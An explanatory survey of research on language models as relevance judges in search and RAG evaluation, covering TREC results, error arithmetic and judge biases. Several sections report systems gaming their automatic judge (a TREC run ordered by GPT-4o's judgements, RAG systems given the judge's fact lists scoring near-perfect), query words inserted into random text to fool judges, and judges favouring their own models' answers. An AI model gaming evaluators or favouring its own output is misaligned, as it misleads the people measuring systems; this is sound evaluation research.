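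Even a well-chosen list of nuggets covers only content. An answer could include both goldfish nuggets about water but place them near the end, contradict them later, or explain them in terms that a child with a new pet wouldn't understand. An answer also gets no credit for a useful fact that was missing from the documents used to make the list. The support check doesn't catch a sentence that accurately repeats a false claim from its source.

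## Whether model judgements rank systems as people do

In the TREC RAG tracks, automatic nugget scores were unreliable on single topics but ranked whole runs much as the assessors did. Plain relevance labels show the same pattern, which is the basis of the best case for replacing assessors. A judge can mislabel many texts and still rank the systems correctly, provided its mistakes don't favour one system over another. Researchers already accept this about human assessors, whose disagreements usually have no effect on an evaluation "unless there are systematic causes", as Faggioli and colleagues note.

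### When errors cancel and when they don't

Suppose a judge accepts a share *s* of the relevant texts it reads and wrongly accepts a share *f* of the non-relevant ones. If a share *p* of a system's texts is really relevant, the share that the judge accepts will on average be

$$ps + (1-p)f = f + (s-f)\,p$$

The expected gap between two systems, A and B, is then

$$(s-f)(p_A - p_B)$$

If *s* is larger than *f*, and each rate is the same for both systems, the errors shrink the better system's lead but don't reverse it.

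Even a poor judge can meet this condition. In a 2023 pilot by Faggioli and colleagues, GPT-3.5 accepted as relevant 1,433 of the 3,427 retrieved passages that TREC assessors had marked relevant, and 1,262 of the 7,401 they had marked non-relevant. That makes *s* about 0.42 and *f* about 0.17. The table applies these rates to two invented search systems.

| | Passages really relevant | Judge's score, same error rates for both | Judge's score if it accepts 25% of B's non-relevant passages |
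|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60% | 32.0% | 32.0% |
| System B | 50% | 29.5% | 33.5% |

With equal error rates, A's lead shrinks from ten points to two and a half, but A still comes first. In the last column, the judge favours one kind of system, and raising one error rate by eight points is enough to put B first. This could happen if System B used a language model to pick passages that sound like direct answers, and the judge accepted too many that answer a different question.

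Accurate labels therefore still matter for rankings, because it takes a larger bias to reverse the order of two systems when the labels are accurate. With the same eight-point bias, a judge with an *s* of 0.90 and an *f* of 0.10 would keep A ahead by 58% to 54%.

Random errors cancel only on average, so a ranking based on few labels can still be wrong by chance. More labels reduce that risk but don't reduce bias, so a cheap but biased judge that labels thousands of queries can produce a wrong ranking with high statistical confidence.

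### The 2023 pilot and UMBRELA

Faggioli and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel all 10,828 passages that assessors had judged for the 2021 Deep Learning track, using a prompt with five labelled examples. They then scored the track's 63 runs with each set of labels. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.86 on nDCG@10, so about 137 of the 1,953 pairs of runs changed order, and the same run came first in both. Memorised labels can't explain this result, because OpenAI had collected GPT-3.5's training data before the track's release, and neither can a bias towards its own output, because none of the runs used GPT-3.5.

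The pilot also showed signs of the smaller gaps that the formula predicts. Under the human labels, 74% of the pairs of runs differed significantly on nDCG@10, against 69% under GPT-3.5's. Despite the high tau, Faggioli and colleagues opposed replacing human assessors with models. They were concerned that models might make systematic errors that nobody had yet identified, and held that a measure of usefulness to people must be based on people's judgements.

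A year later, Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) released *UMBRELA*, an open-source version of the method Thomas and colleagues described at Bing. UMBRELA gives GPT-4o a query, a passage and a four-grade scale, and has it weigh the same two aspects, match with intent and trustworthiness, before choosing a grade. The researchers tested it on retrieved passages from five Deep Learning tracks.

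| Track | Runs | Kappa with assessors, two grades | Tau between rankings, nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 36 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 2020 | 59 | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| 2021 | 62 | 0.49 | 0.93 |
| 2022 | 60 | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| 2023 | 35 | 0.42 | 0.91 |

GPT-4o agreed with the assessors on about 75% of the passages they had marked non-relevant, but on only about 30% of those they had marked highly relevant. These disagreements barely affected how systems were ranked. The 2019 track had the highest agreement on labels (kappa) but the second-lowest agreement on rankings (tau), so better labels did not reliably produce better rankings.

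Some of the mismatches look like human mistakes. For the query "what is the daily life of thai people", an assessor gave the top grade to a passage about the colours of the Thai flag, and GPT-4o gave it a zero. But the assessors' labels for these tracks were already public, so GPT-4o may have been trained on some of them.

### The claim that models can replace assessors

The 2024 RAG track, described in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024), provided a cleaner test. Its 301 queries were fresh from Bing's logs and were released only weeks before the deadline. Nineteen teams submitted 77 runs of retrieved passages. NIST assessors judged the passages for 27 of the queries entirely by hand, and UMBRELA, again using GPT-4o, labelled the same passages.

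| Measure | Tau for whole runs | Average tau for single queries |
|---|---|---|
| nDCG@20 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| nDCG@100 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Recall@100 | 0.93 | 0.83 |

On nDCG@20, about 160 of the 2,926 pairs of runs changed order when UMBRELA's judgements replaced the assessors'. UMBRELA was more lenient, marking about a third of the passages non-relevant, while the assessors marked about half. Most of that leniency evidently applied to all the runs alike.

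The higher figures for the first hundred results fit the idea that errors average out over more labels. They may also be partly artificial, because the pool held only the top 20 passages from each run. Many lower-ranked passages therefore had no label from either judge and counted as non-relevant in both evaluations.

Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA's labels "can replace fully manual judgments" for comparing whole runs, and found no clear gain from having people filter or edit the labels. They didn't have a second person judge the same queries, so the track has no tau between human assessors for comparison. On other collections, swapping one set of human labels for another gave a tau of about 0.9. By that standard, UMBRELA ranked the full set of runs about as well as another assessor would have.

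The result depended on averaging over enough queries. When they repeated the nDCG@20 comparison with random samples of 18 of the 27 queries, tau averaged 0.81, and with nine queries it averaged 0.77. They consider about ten queries enough for a reasonable ranking, but a tau of 0.77 means that the two rankings put more than a tenth of the pairs of systems in opposite orders.

### Close contests at the top

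A ranking of 77 runs contains many easy comparisons between strong systems and weak ones. Clarke and Dietz (2024) reanalysed the same data in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* and found that tau fell from 0.89 across all runs to 0.51 among the 20 that scored best under human labels, and to 0.56 among the best 15. Nearly a quarter of the pairs in the top 20 changed order. UMBRELA's top run ranked fifth under human labels, and the run that ranked first under human labels fell to sixth.

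This matters because researchers usually want to show that a new system beats the best existing ones. The difference between a good system and a bad one is less often in doubt. Pairs of runs within the top 20 are about a tenth of all pairs in the top 60, but by a rough calculation from the taus, they are about a third of the top-60 pairs that changed order.

Part of the fall in tau is unavoidable because the best systems have similar scores, so a small change in the labels can reverse their order. Swapping one assessor for another would also lower tau in this group, but nobody has measured by how much, because each of these queries had only one assessor. The human ranking is based on just 27 queries and has no error bars, so some of its order may be chance, as Clarke and Dietz acknowledge. Their figures show that a tau of 0.89 for the whole field was no evidence that UMBRELA ranked the top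 systems as well as a second assessor would, but they don't show that it ranked them worse.

A run from the team WaterlooClarke came fifth under UMBRELA and 28th under the assessors, a gap too large to attribute to close scores. The team had built the run to exploit automatic evaluation, using GPT-4o's relevance judgements to order the passages. This is an extreme form of the bias in the invented example. Clarke and Dietz also simulated what would happen if every team did something similar.

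### Differences that only the model finds

When system A scores higher than system B, a developer still needs to know whether the lead would hold on a different set of queries. A significance test estimates this from how consistent the lead is across queries. If a judge consistently favours B, the test can't distinguish that bias from a real advantage.

In *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025) looked for such cases in the five Deep Learning tracks. They used an existing data set in which GPT-4 had labelled passages for the queries that the assessors had not judged. They compared every pair of runs twice, once on the human-judged queries and once on the GPT-4-judged ones. The last column below shows how many of the pairs that did not differ significantly under human labels did so under GPT-4's, with the same number of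 queries in each comparison. The middle column uses a version of tau that gives more weight to errors near the top of the ranking.

| Track | Tau, nDCG | Top-weighted tau, nDCG | Differences found only with GPT-4's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 42% |
| 2020 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 37% |
| 2021 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 36% |
| 2022 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 45% |
| 2023 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 67% |

With average precision, which treats relevance as yes or no, the last column would run from 38% to 72%. When Otero and colleagues used all the queries that GPT-4 had labelled, the figures rose to between 54% and 94% across both measures, partly because smaller differences, including real ones, can be detected with a larger sample.

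The case against GPT-4 is weaker than these numbers suggest. GPT-4 and the human assessors labelled different queries, so the comparison mixes the effect of changing the judge with that of changing the queries. Two groups of human assessors working on different queries would also disagree about which differences between systems are significant, but Otero and colleagues did not measure that disagreement as a control. A non-significant result under human labels may also mean only that there were too few queries to detect a real difference.

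The percentages also apply only to pairs with no significant difference under human labels, which are a minority. In Faggioli and colleagues' pilot on the 2021 track, they were about a quarter of all pairs. If that share holds here, 36% of them is about 9% of all pairs. The pilot compared human and model labels on the same queries, and the model's labels produced fewer significant differences overall.

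The reanalysis shows that a run can gain or lose many places even when tau for the whole field is high. Otero and colleagues found a few that moved by more than 40 places, so a high tau doesn't assure researchers that their own system is ranked as people would rank it.

### The choice of measure

Most of these tests use nDCG, and their results may not hold for other measures. *NORMASTCU* (Fernandes, Castro and colleagues, 2026) compared four measures on 46 queries about Brazilian legal documents. Up to four auditors from Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts graded each of 812 query-document pairs from 0 to 2, and the average grade served as the reference. Three models graded the same pairs, either directly or after writing a short reason. Fernandes and colleagues then ranked 15 search systems with each set of labels.

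The table shows each model's average absolute error against the auditors' mean grade, followed by tau with the reference ranking. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) depends only on how high the first relevant document appears.

| Model and prompt | Average error | Precision@10 | Recall@10 | nDCG@10 | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, grade only | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reason first | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
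| GPT-5-mini, grade only | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5-mini, reason first | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Sabiazinho-4, grade only | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Sabiazinho-4, reason first | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

Sabiazinho-4, a Brazilian Portuguese model, produced the labels with the largest errors but one of the best rankings of the 15 systems. It rated relevance far too high, but apparently in much the same way for every system. The labels with the smallest errors gave one of the worst rankings.

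None of the six sets of labels reached 0.9 on precision or recall. Both measures count a partly relevant document as fully relevant, so wrongly grading a document 1 affects them as much as wrongly grading it 2. nDCG gives a grade of 1 less weight. The models marked between 392 and 603 of the documents at least partly relevant, compared with 299 in the reference. Precision also did not separate the systems well on this collection. All 15 scored between 0.14 and 0.19, and moving one relevant document into or out of the top ten changes a query's score by 0.10.

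Single auditors did not always match the reference ranking either. On nDCG, two auditors' agreement with it was 0.94 and 0.92, but the other two were both at 0.54. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that a model may be a steadier judge than a single person when the budget covers only one assessor. That conclusion is weakly supported, since the two low-scoring auditors left 87 and 99 pairs unjudged. Eight of the 15 systems were also variants of the same keyword method, so this is a narrow test of whether the models treat different kinds of system alike.

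*Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* also reports many mismatched labels alongside its high taus. Jev, a newer kind of model that returns a structured decision instead of text, matched only 55% of the reference labels on this collection.

### TREC 2025: good rankings from poor labels

The 2025 RAG track shows the same contrast on a larger scale. Upadhyay and colleagues published nDCG@30 scores for retrieval runs on 22 queries. Ranking the runs by the scores from the organisers' group of models, which included GPT-4.1, gives a tau of about 0.92 with the assessors' ranking. Only 41 of 1,035 pairs of runs are in a different order, and the same two runs come first and second in both rankings.

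Among the top 20 runs, tau was about 0.81, much higher than the 0.51 that Clarke and Dietz found a year earlier. Among the top ten, it fell to 0.51, but all the changes of order there involved runs that the assessors had placed third to ninth, whose human scores lay within 0.026 of one another. With 22 queries, differences that small may not be real. The improvement over 2024 is encouraging, but the queries, runs and judges were all different, so the stronger models may not be the reason for it.

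In the track's separate relevance-judgement task, the best entry, from gpt-oss-120b, matched 34% of the assessors' labels, with a kappa of 0.21. Two other entries matched 32% but had kappas of 0.01 and 0.00, so they agreed with the assessors about as often as chance would predict. An entry from the organisers, "ensemble_umbrela1", matched 27%, with a kappa of 0.18. Judging by its name, it was probably the combination they used for scoring or a close variant.

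The two results are compatible. On a five-grade scale, a judge can easily miss the exact grade by a little. A judge that graded every passage one grade too high would match few labels but could still rank the systems well.

### What carries over to generated answers

All of these studies tested judgements of retrieved text. The formula doesn't depend on where a text came from, so it applies equally to generated answers, but errors in judging them are less likely to cancel.

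One reason is that there are fewer labels to average. A run scored on its first 20 passages for 27 queries has up to 540 labels, while a system that writes one answer per query has only 27 if the judge gives each answer a single verdict. Suppose a judge has GPT-3.5's error rates from the pilot, makes its errors independently, and compares two systems whose real scores are 60% and 50%. It would put them in the wrong order about 18% of the time with 540 labels per system, and about 42% of the time with 27, which is little better than tossing a coin. A more accurate judge would do better in both cases, but it would still have far fewer labels in the second.

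Search systems also return many of the same passages. A passage gets the same label whichever system returns it, so a wrong label on a shared passage largely cancels out when the systems are compared. Two generative systems almost never write the same answer, so each wrong label helps or hurts only one of them.

Bias is probably the greater danger. A search system can benefit from a judge's bias only by picking passages that the judge overrates, and all the systems pick from the same collection. But a generative system has habits of length, tone and phrasing that affect everything it writes. If the judge favours long answers, for example, its error rates will differ between a wordy system and a terse one on every query, so the errors won't cancel however many queries are judged.

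Checking an answer against a list of facts or questions solves part of the problem, because each answer gets many labels, and each label concerns content more than style. The results are mixed. In the 2024 RAG track, automatic nugget scores ranked systems about as well as UMBRELA's labels did, but in RAGTIME the tau was only 0.549. For the 2025 track on news trustworthiness, Zhang and colleagues gave their automatic judge the assessors' instructions, along with labelled examples from baseline runs that they left out of the test. Its ranking of the report-writing systems had a tau of 0.872 with the human ranking. In the track's other task, where systems wrote questions for readers to ask about an article, tau was 0.678.

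For generated answers, there is a reasonable case for replacing human assessors with a model that works from a checklist, if the aim is to separate clearly better systems from clearly worse ones. There is much less support for having the model give a single verdict on each whole answer. In CrowdRAG-25, GPT-4o's agreement with the crowd workers was so close to chance that averaging its verdicts would reveal little about which systems were better, even if its errors were unbiased.

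TREC Auto-Judge, a project that compares model judges across several TREC tracks, tests this more directly. Each participating team submits a grade for every system's response to every topic, and the organisers compare the resulting rankings with the official human ones. A pilot ran until the end of January 2026. The organisers plan to name the judge with the best average result and recommend it to researchers for use when they can't get human labels. The main score is Kendall's tau over the whole leaderboard, so a judge that separates strong systems from weak ones could win even if it puts the best few in the wrong order.

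## Systematic errors and circular evaluation

Averaging over many queries does not remove errors that consistently favor some systems over others. Researchers have measured several such errors in model judges, and the most troublesome one arises when the system being evaluated includes the model that judges it.

### Overrating

*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models grade retrieved passages too high. It tests four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using versions of the UMBRELA prompt and passages from the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks. The table shows the 2019 results on the four-grade scale. The last row shows the expected results for a judge that picks grades at random, calculated from the track's label counts.

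| Judge | Graded too high | Graded too low | Average shift, in grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 62% | 8% | +0.74 |
| Mistral 7B | 54% | 10% | +0.56 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50% | 12% | +0.56 |
| Qwen3 8B | 47% | 10% | +0.46 |
| *Random grades* | 55% | 20% | +0.71 |

People gave 56% of these passages a 0, the lowest grade, so any wrong grade on those passages must be too high. Even random grades would be too high nearly three times as often as too low. The four models' grades were too high four to seven times as often as too low, so the models do overrate relevance, but less than the raw percentages suggest. Most of the errors were mild. The models often called a non-relevant passage slightly or moderately relevant, but seldom gave it the top grade.

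The models' confidence did not help identify wrong labels. When they had to choose between relevant and non-relevant, every model gave its chosen label an average probability above 95%, whether the label was right or wrong.

Yu and colleagues also tried pairwise judgement, showing each pair of passages in both orders. The models chose the worse passage in both orders for only 4–10% of pairs, but they changed their choice with the order for 24–45%. Yu and colleagues count those reversals as overrating because the model failed to tell a good passage from a worse one, but the reversals could equally be position bias.

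Some larger models overrate relevance, but others do not. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models on retrieved passages, 33% of which assessors had marked relevant. With the same short prompt, Command R+ marked 84% relevant, Claude 3 Opus 61%, GPT-4 53% and GPT-4o 32%. Some models are too strict. In *LLMs as Assessors* (Saha, Mitra and Dutta, 2026), GPT-4o-mini identified only 57% of the relevant Wikipedia articles in one collection and 64% in another. Llama 3.1 8B identified more than 90%, but it also marked as relevant about 70% of the non-relevant articles that search systems had ranked highly.

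The cause of overrating is not settled. Leaving out a description of what the searcher wanted contributes to it, since judges were stricter when given fuller topics. Passage length may also contribute. Yu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite passages without changing their meaning, and shortening a passage lowered its grade with all four models. Lengthening raised the grades of passages that had started low, but could lower those of the best ones. Gemini itself checked that the rewrites kept the meaning, so some shortened passages may have lost the detail that answered the query and deserved their lower grades.

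### Query words in irrelevant text

Alaofi and colleagues read the passages that models had wrongly accepted and found that many contained the words of the query but no useful answer. Passages that GPT-4 wrongly accepted contained 80% of the query's words on average, compared with 69% for those it correctly rejected.

To test whether the words themselves were responsible, the researchers made a passage of 100 random English words for each of 53 queries and inserted the query somewhere in the middle. Such a passage should get a 0. With the short prompt, GPT-4 gave the top grade to about 26% of them. It did so much less often with two longer prompts, one asking for an explanation and the other for separate scores on intent and trustworthiness. Inserting the query affected GPT-4o far less than most of the other models, especially in the nonsense passages. All the models were affected more when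 the query was inserted into real but non-relevant passages, though GPT-4 usually raised the grades of those only to a 1.

Ordinary agreement figures would not have revealed the problem. The short prompt did well on kappa but worst on the nonsense test, so an evaluator choosing by kappa alone could easily have picked it.

Yu and colleagues separated the effect of a query's words from the effect of meaning by adding one sentence to the start of non-relevant passages. For the query "do goldfish grow", one added sentence answered the question without using its words, saying that "these orange cyprinids" keep increasing in size. Another mentioned "goldfish" and "grow" only as an example of word grouping. A third was just the query. Gemma graded passages with the word-grouping sentence about as highly as those with the real answer, and gave the top grade to most passages that began with the query.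 Qwen gave most passages with the word-grouping sentence a 0, and both Qwen and Mistral were fairly resistant to the added query.

Most models gave the real answer a 1 or a 2. Yu and colleagues regard this as a failure to recognise meaning when the words don't match, but a 2 is arguably correct, because the track's scale uses that grade for an answer hidden among other material.

Saha and colleagues found that, among highly ranked non-relevant articles, Llama 3.1 8B's relevance estimates correlated only weakly (0.26 to 0.28) with a standard keyword-matching score. This is compatible with Alaofi and colleagues' result, although Saha and colleagues present it as contrary. Nearly all articles near the top of search results match some of the query's words, so their keyword scores vary little, which weakens any correlation. Alaofi and colleagues' insertion of query words is the stronger test because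 it changes nothing else about the passage.

These experiments used retrieved text. Generated answers often begin by restating the question, which might lead a language model to rate them as more relevant, but the size of that effect is unknown. Alaofi and colleagues acknowledge that words matching the query also sway people.

### Right labels for the wrong reasons

A judge can label a text correctly while relying on the wrong part of it. Saha and colleagues tested for this using two collections of Wikipedia articles, from 2009 and 2010, in which human assessors had highlighted every relevant passage. They showed models six worked examples, then asked them to copy out the relevant parts of articles that people had judged relevant.

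In its best overall setting on the 2009 collection, Llama 3.1 8B found 71% of the text that people had highlighted, but only 52% of what it copied had been highlighted. It found that much mostly by copying a lot of text, taking more than half of the article in 81% of cases. GPT-4.1-mini was more selective. With one set of examples, it found 72% of the highlighted text, and 62% of what it selected had been highlighted. Both models did worse when the relevant text was a small part of a long article or was spread across several places.

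On the hardest articles, less than 10% of what either of the first two models copied was correct, compared with 15–25% for GPT-4o-mini. Saha and colleagues attribute the improvement to its stronger reasoning, but they chose those articles because the first two models had failed on them, so almost any third model would have looked better.

The study doesn't prove that the models based their labels on the wrong text. They labelled the articles in response to one prompt and copied out passages in response to another, so the passages they copied afterwards may not be what led to the labels. The study also lacks a second person's highlighting to show how much two people would differ. Still, a model that can't find the useful part of a long text is unlikely to notice that the rest is padding. The ACORN ratings exposed the same weakness with generated explanations.

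### Favouring text from the same model

Evaluators of generated text have an extra worry, which is that a model may overrate answers it wrote itself. Comparing the scores a model gives itself with those it gives others can't settle this, since its answers may really be better. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human scores to separate the two explanations. In simplified form, they fitted this equation:

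$$\text{judge's score} = \delta + \beta \times \text{human score} + \gamma \times \text{own} + \lambda \times \text{family}$$

δ measures how lenient or strict the judge is overall, and β measures how closely its scores follow human ones. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise. "Family" is 1 if another model from the same developer's series wrote it and 0 otherwise. Suppose β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and δ is zero. If people give two answers 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.40 to an unrelated model's answer and 0.65 to its own.

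Trained annotators and nine models scored 5,364 answers and summaries, all written by the same nine models, for qualities such as completeness and helpfulness. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own output. Two older Claude models showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own output. GPT and Claude models also favoured output from other models in their own family. Controlling for length made practically no difference.

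The bias was about 0.02 on a scale where most averages lay between 0.90 and 1.0. The gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about the same size, so the bias could change which of them ranked higher. The human scores were noisy, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.28.

Current models show the same preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer 620 real questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, without names and in random order. The researchers measured bias by subtracting the rank a model gave its own answer from the average rank the other seven gave it. If the others placed an answer fourth on average and its own model placed it third, the bias was one position.

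All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 positions on average. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was 0.53 to 0.62 positions. Telling the judges which model had written each answer slightly reduced the bias, by about 0.09 positions, so it is unlikely to come from models favouring their own names. More probably, a model applies the same idea of a good answer when it writes and when it judges. The study compared each model's rankings only with those of other models, so it can't show which rankings doctors would have agreed with.

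Faulty labels can also make judges appear to prefer answers from their own model. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) compared same-model and different-model judges on identical RAG answers. Its labels recorded whether an answer had adopted a false claim that the researchers had introduced. An answer could avoid that claim and still misstate its source in another way, so a judge that objected to it was not necessarily wrong. The study attributes an apparent same-model effect to this mismatch between what the labels recorded and what the judges assessed, rather than to leniency.

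### Favouring rankers built on language models

Search systems often use a re-ranker, a model that reorders the first set of results. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, tested whether model judges favour re-rankers built on language models. They reordered the same search results in several ways and scored each list with human labels and with Gemini's. One artificial list put the passages in perfect order according to the human labels, and others swapped a few of its best passages with its worst. The table gives nDCG@10 for some of the lists on the 2019 Deep Learning track.

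| How the list was ordered | Human labels | Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect order by human labels | 0.892 | 0.864 |
| Same, with the top two and bottom two swapped | 0.713 | 0.783 |
| Re-ranker built on Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Re-ranker built on FLAN-T5-XXL | 0.712 | 0.926 |
| BM25, a keyword method | 0.506 | 0.712 |

When scored with Gemini's labels, every language-model re-ranker scored higher than the list that was perfect by human labels. Balog and colleagues call this a clear and substantial bias towards language-model rankers.

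The BM25 result weakens that interpretation, because BM25 contains no language model yet gained 0.21 under Gemini's labels, as much as the re-rankers did. Only the artificial lists did not gain. The perfect list was built from one set of human labels, so it would lose its advantage under anyone else's, including another person's. The swapped list had obviously bad passages at the top, whereas a real search system's mistakes usually look plausible. It is fairer to conclude that Gemini overrated plausible mistakes, whichever kind of system made them.

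In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) report more direct evidence of favouritism. They had eight re-rankers act as judges, each labelling passages as relevant or not, then used those labels to score all eight re-rankers and BM25. Each judge tended to rate its own re-ranker highest, then others from the same family, then the rest. The judges also often rated BM25 higher than UMBRELA did.

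Balog and colleagues found no bias towards text that a model had reworded. Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote 4,000 passages, and Gemini 1.5 Pro graded the new versions slightly lower than the originals, if anything. The rewrites kept the content that a person had chosen. When models write their own answers, they also choose the content, which may explain much of the self-preference.

### When every system contains the judge

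The extreme case is circular evaluation, in which a system picks its output with the same judge that later scores it. The judge will score that output highly whether or not people do. Clarke and Dietz simulated this with the retrieval runs from the 2024 RAG track. They reordered the passages in every run by UMBRELA's grades, then scored the new runs twice, once with the same grades and once with human labels.

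Every run was now ordered by UMBRELA's grades, so a run could lose points under UMBRELA only by failing to retrieve passages that UMBRELA graded highly. Twelve systems had near-perfect scores above 0.95 under UMBRELA but scored between 0.68 and 0.72 under human labels.

The two rankings also diverged. Among the top 60 systems, tau between them fell from about 0.85 before the reordering to 0.63, and the share of system pairs ranked in opposite order rose from 8% to 18%. Tau was 0.44 among the top 20, 0.38 among the top ten and −0.40 among the top five.

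The negative figure is the most striking result but also the least reliable. Of the ten pairs among the five systems, three were in the same order and seven in the opposite order, and a random ordering would match at least that poorly about 24% of the time. The reordering had also pushed the best systems' human scores close together, so any judge would have struggled to separate them. The inflated scores are much stronger evidence of circularity than the reversed order.

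Reordering by UMBRELA's grades also generally raised the scores under human labels, so the systems did improve. An honest developer would therefore have good reason to add the judge to a system. But the developer then can't use the same judge to measure how large the improvement is, because it gives near-perfect scores to systems that score about 0.7 under human labels.

The WaterlooClarke run that came fifth under UMBRELA and 28th under the assessors had already shown that the risk was practical.

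### Why generated answers are more exposed

A model that writes answers can produce whatever the judge rewards, and the same model may do both jobs. Li and colleagues note that this is increasingly common and that the overlap may be accidental, for instance when two teams pick the same popular model or write similar prompts.

*Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li et al., 2026) tested how much a report-writing RAG system could gain in this way by giving it different amounts of information about an automatic judge that checks for expected facts and citation support. People wrote the expected facts for all 19 requests, and the system and the judge both used Llama 3.3 70B.

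When the system had access only to the judge's prompts, the share of supported citations rose by about a fifth, but the reports didn't generally cover more of the expected facts. When it also had the list of expected facts, it scored 0.97 to 0.99 on every measure. The researchers then compared an ordinary report with an optimised one on the same topic and could not agree on which contained more relevant facts. One topic is too few to settle the matter, but a report with a near-perfect score should have been easier to tell apart from an ordinary one.

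The team also entered versions of the system in TREC 2025. In RAGTIME, a model checked the citations. Filtering with similar checks raised support from 0.83 to 0.99, and all the filtered versions scored at least 0.97. In the RAG track, people checked the citations, and the team's versions scored between 0.59 and 0.80. The tasks differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the judge alone. But the automatic scores were too close together to distinguish between the filtered versions, while the human scores still varied.

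### Does a judge cap what it can measure?

Soboroff argues that these problems arise because retrieving a document and judging it are the same task. Both predict whether a person would find the document relevant. An evaluation treats the judge's predictions, the labels, as the truth, so no system can score higher than one that reproduces them exactly. A system that predicts relevance more accurately than the judge must disagree with it on some documents, and it loses points for each disagreement.

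If a model used as the judge wrongly treats five years as the maximum lifespan of a goldfish, a correct answer of more than ten years will lose to one that repeats the judge's mistake. Soboroff expects newer models to look worse than older ones when an older model made the labels. He accepts that human labels also limit the performance an evaluation can measure, but regards human performance as the right target.

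The proof holds for the highest possible score, but a judge can still recognise a system better than itself. For example, a judge that accepts 90% of relevant answers and 10% of non-relevant ones, whichever system wrote them, will give an average score of 90% to a system whose answers are all relevant and 74% to one whose answers are relevant 80% of the time. It ranks the perfect system first despite making mistakes that the system doesn't.

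The ranking becomes wrong when a third system copies the judge. Suppose half of the answers this system drafts are relevant, and it submits only the drafts that the judge accepts. It will score 100% and rank above the perfect system, although only 90% of the answers it submits are relevant. The ceiling therefore does the most harm when a system contains or imitates its judge.

Balog and colleagues' results also count against the prediction that newer models will look worse. With the older Gemini 1 Pro as the judge, the re-ranker built on the newer Gemini 1.5 Flash got the highest score of any re-ranker on both collections. Human labels put it first on one collection and third on the other. Family bias may have raised its score from the Gemini judge.

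Soboroff allows an exception for a judge with information about relevance that the systems lack. His example is a 2007 experiment in which a program learned from some of the assessors' labels for a topic and then labelled more documents. For generated answers, the judge could have a reference answer, a list of facts chosen by people, or a description of the reader, none of which the system being judged sees. In the *Judge's Verdict* tests, a model from 2024 matched experts when it had a reference answer, although it might have struggled to write that answer itself.

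This exception is sound but has two limits. First, the advantage disappears if the system gets the same information, as the near-perfect scores in Dietz and colleagues' experiment show. Second, a ceiling remains, because an answer gets no credit for a correct and useful fact that isn't on the list. That ceiling is now the judgement of the people who wrote the list, which is much closer to what Soboroff wants.

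Evaluation might also avoid circularity if checking is easier than writing. Deciding whether a cited page supports a sentence requires only the two texts, while writing the sentence requires finding the page first. Judging relevance doesn't have this advantage when the query leaves the purpose unclear. A judge that isn't told whether "types of dysarthria" came from a patient's sibling or a doctor has no more information about what the searcher needs than the writer had.

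None of these experiments compares how well one model writes answers with how well it checks them. Clarke and Dietz's simulation offers indirect support, since using UMBRELA's grades improved most of the runs under human labels, so the grades must have added something the original systems lacked. But a developer can build that advantage into a system by drafting several answers and keeping the one the judge prefers. The system then takes on the judge's skill and errors, so the judge can no longer evaluate it fairly.

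### Panels of different models

The most common advice is to use several judges from different model families. Balog and colleagues, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, and Ansari and colleagues all recommend this, but none tests whether a panel's ranking is closer to people's than a single judge's is.

There is some arithmetical reason to expect a panel to help. If a panel of eight averages its rankings and one member places its own answer 1.22 positions too high, the answer gains only about 0.15 positions overall. If every competing model is also on the panel, similar biases partly cancel. A competitor with no related model on the panel would still be at a disadvantage.

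Spiliopoulou and colleagues provide the best indirect evidence. They removed one family of models from the comparison, used its average scores in place of the human ones, and re-estimated the remaining judges' biases. The estimates were similar to those based on human scores. Evaluators without human labels can therefore use judges from another family to detect self-preference. With human scores, they can also estimate each judge's bias and subtract it.

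Using two models from the same family gives weaker protection against circular evaluation. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) trained a RAG system with a reward model that had learned from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's labels, then evaluated the system with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. This avoids using the same model twice, but the family bias found in *Play Favorites* suggests that the two models may share preferences. The paper also reports a kappa of 0.82 between the reward model and human labels on 100 samples, which is more reassuring than the change of Claude version.

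A panel of judges can't remove an error that all its members share. If every judge overrates answers that echo the query, their average score will be too high as well, and it will look more trustworthy because the judges agree.

### Hidden prompts and blind tests

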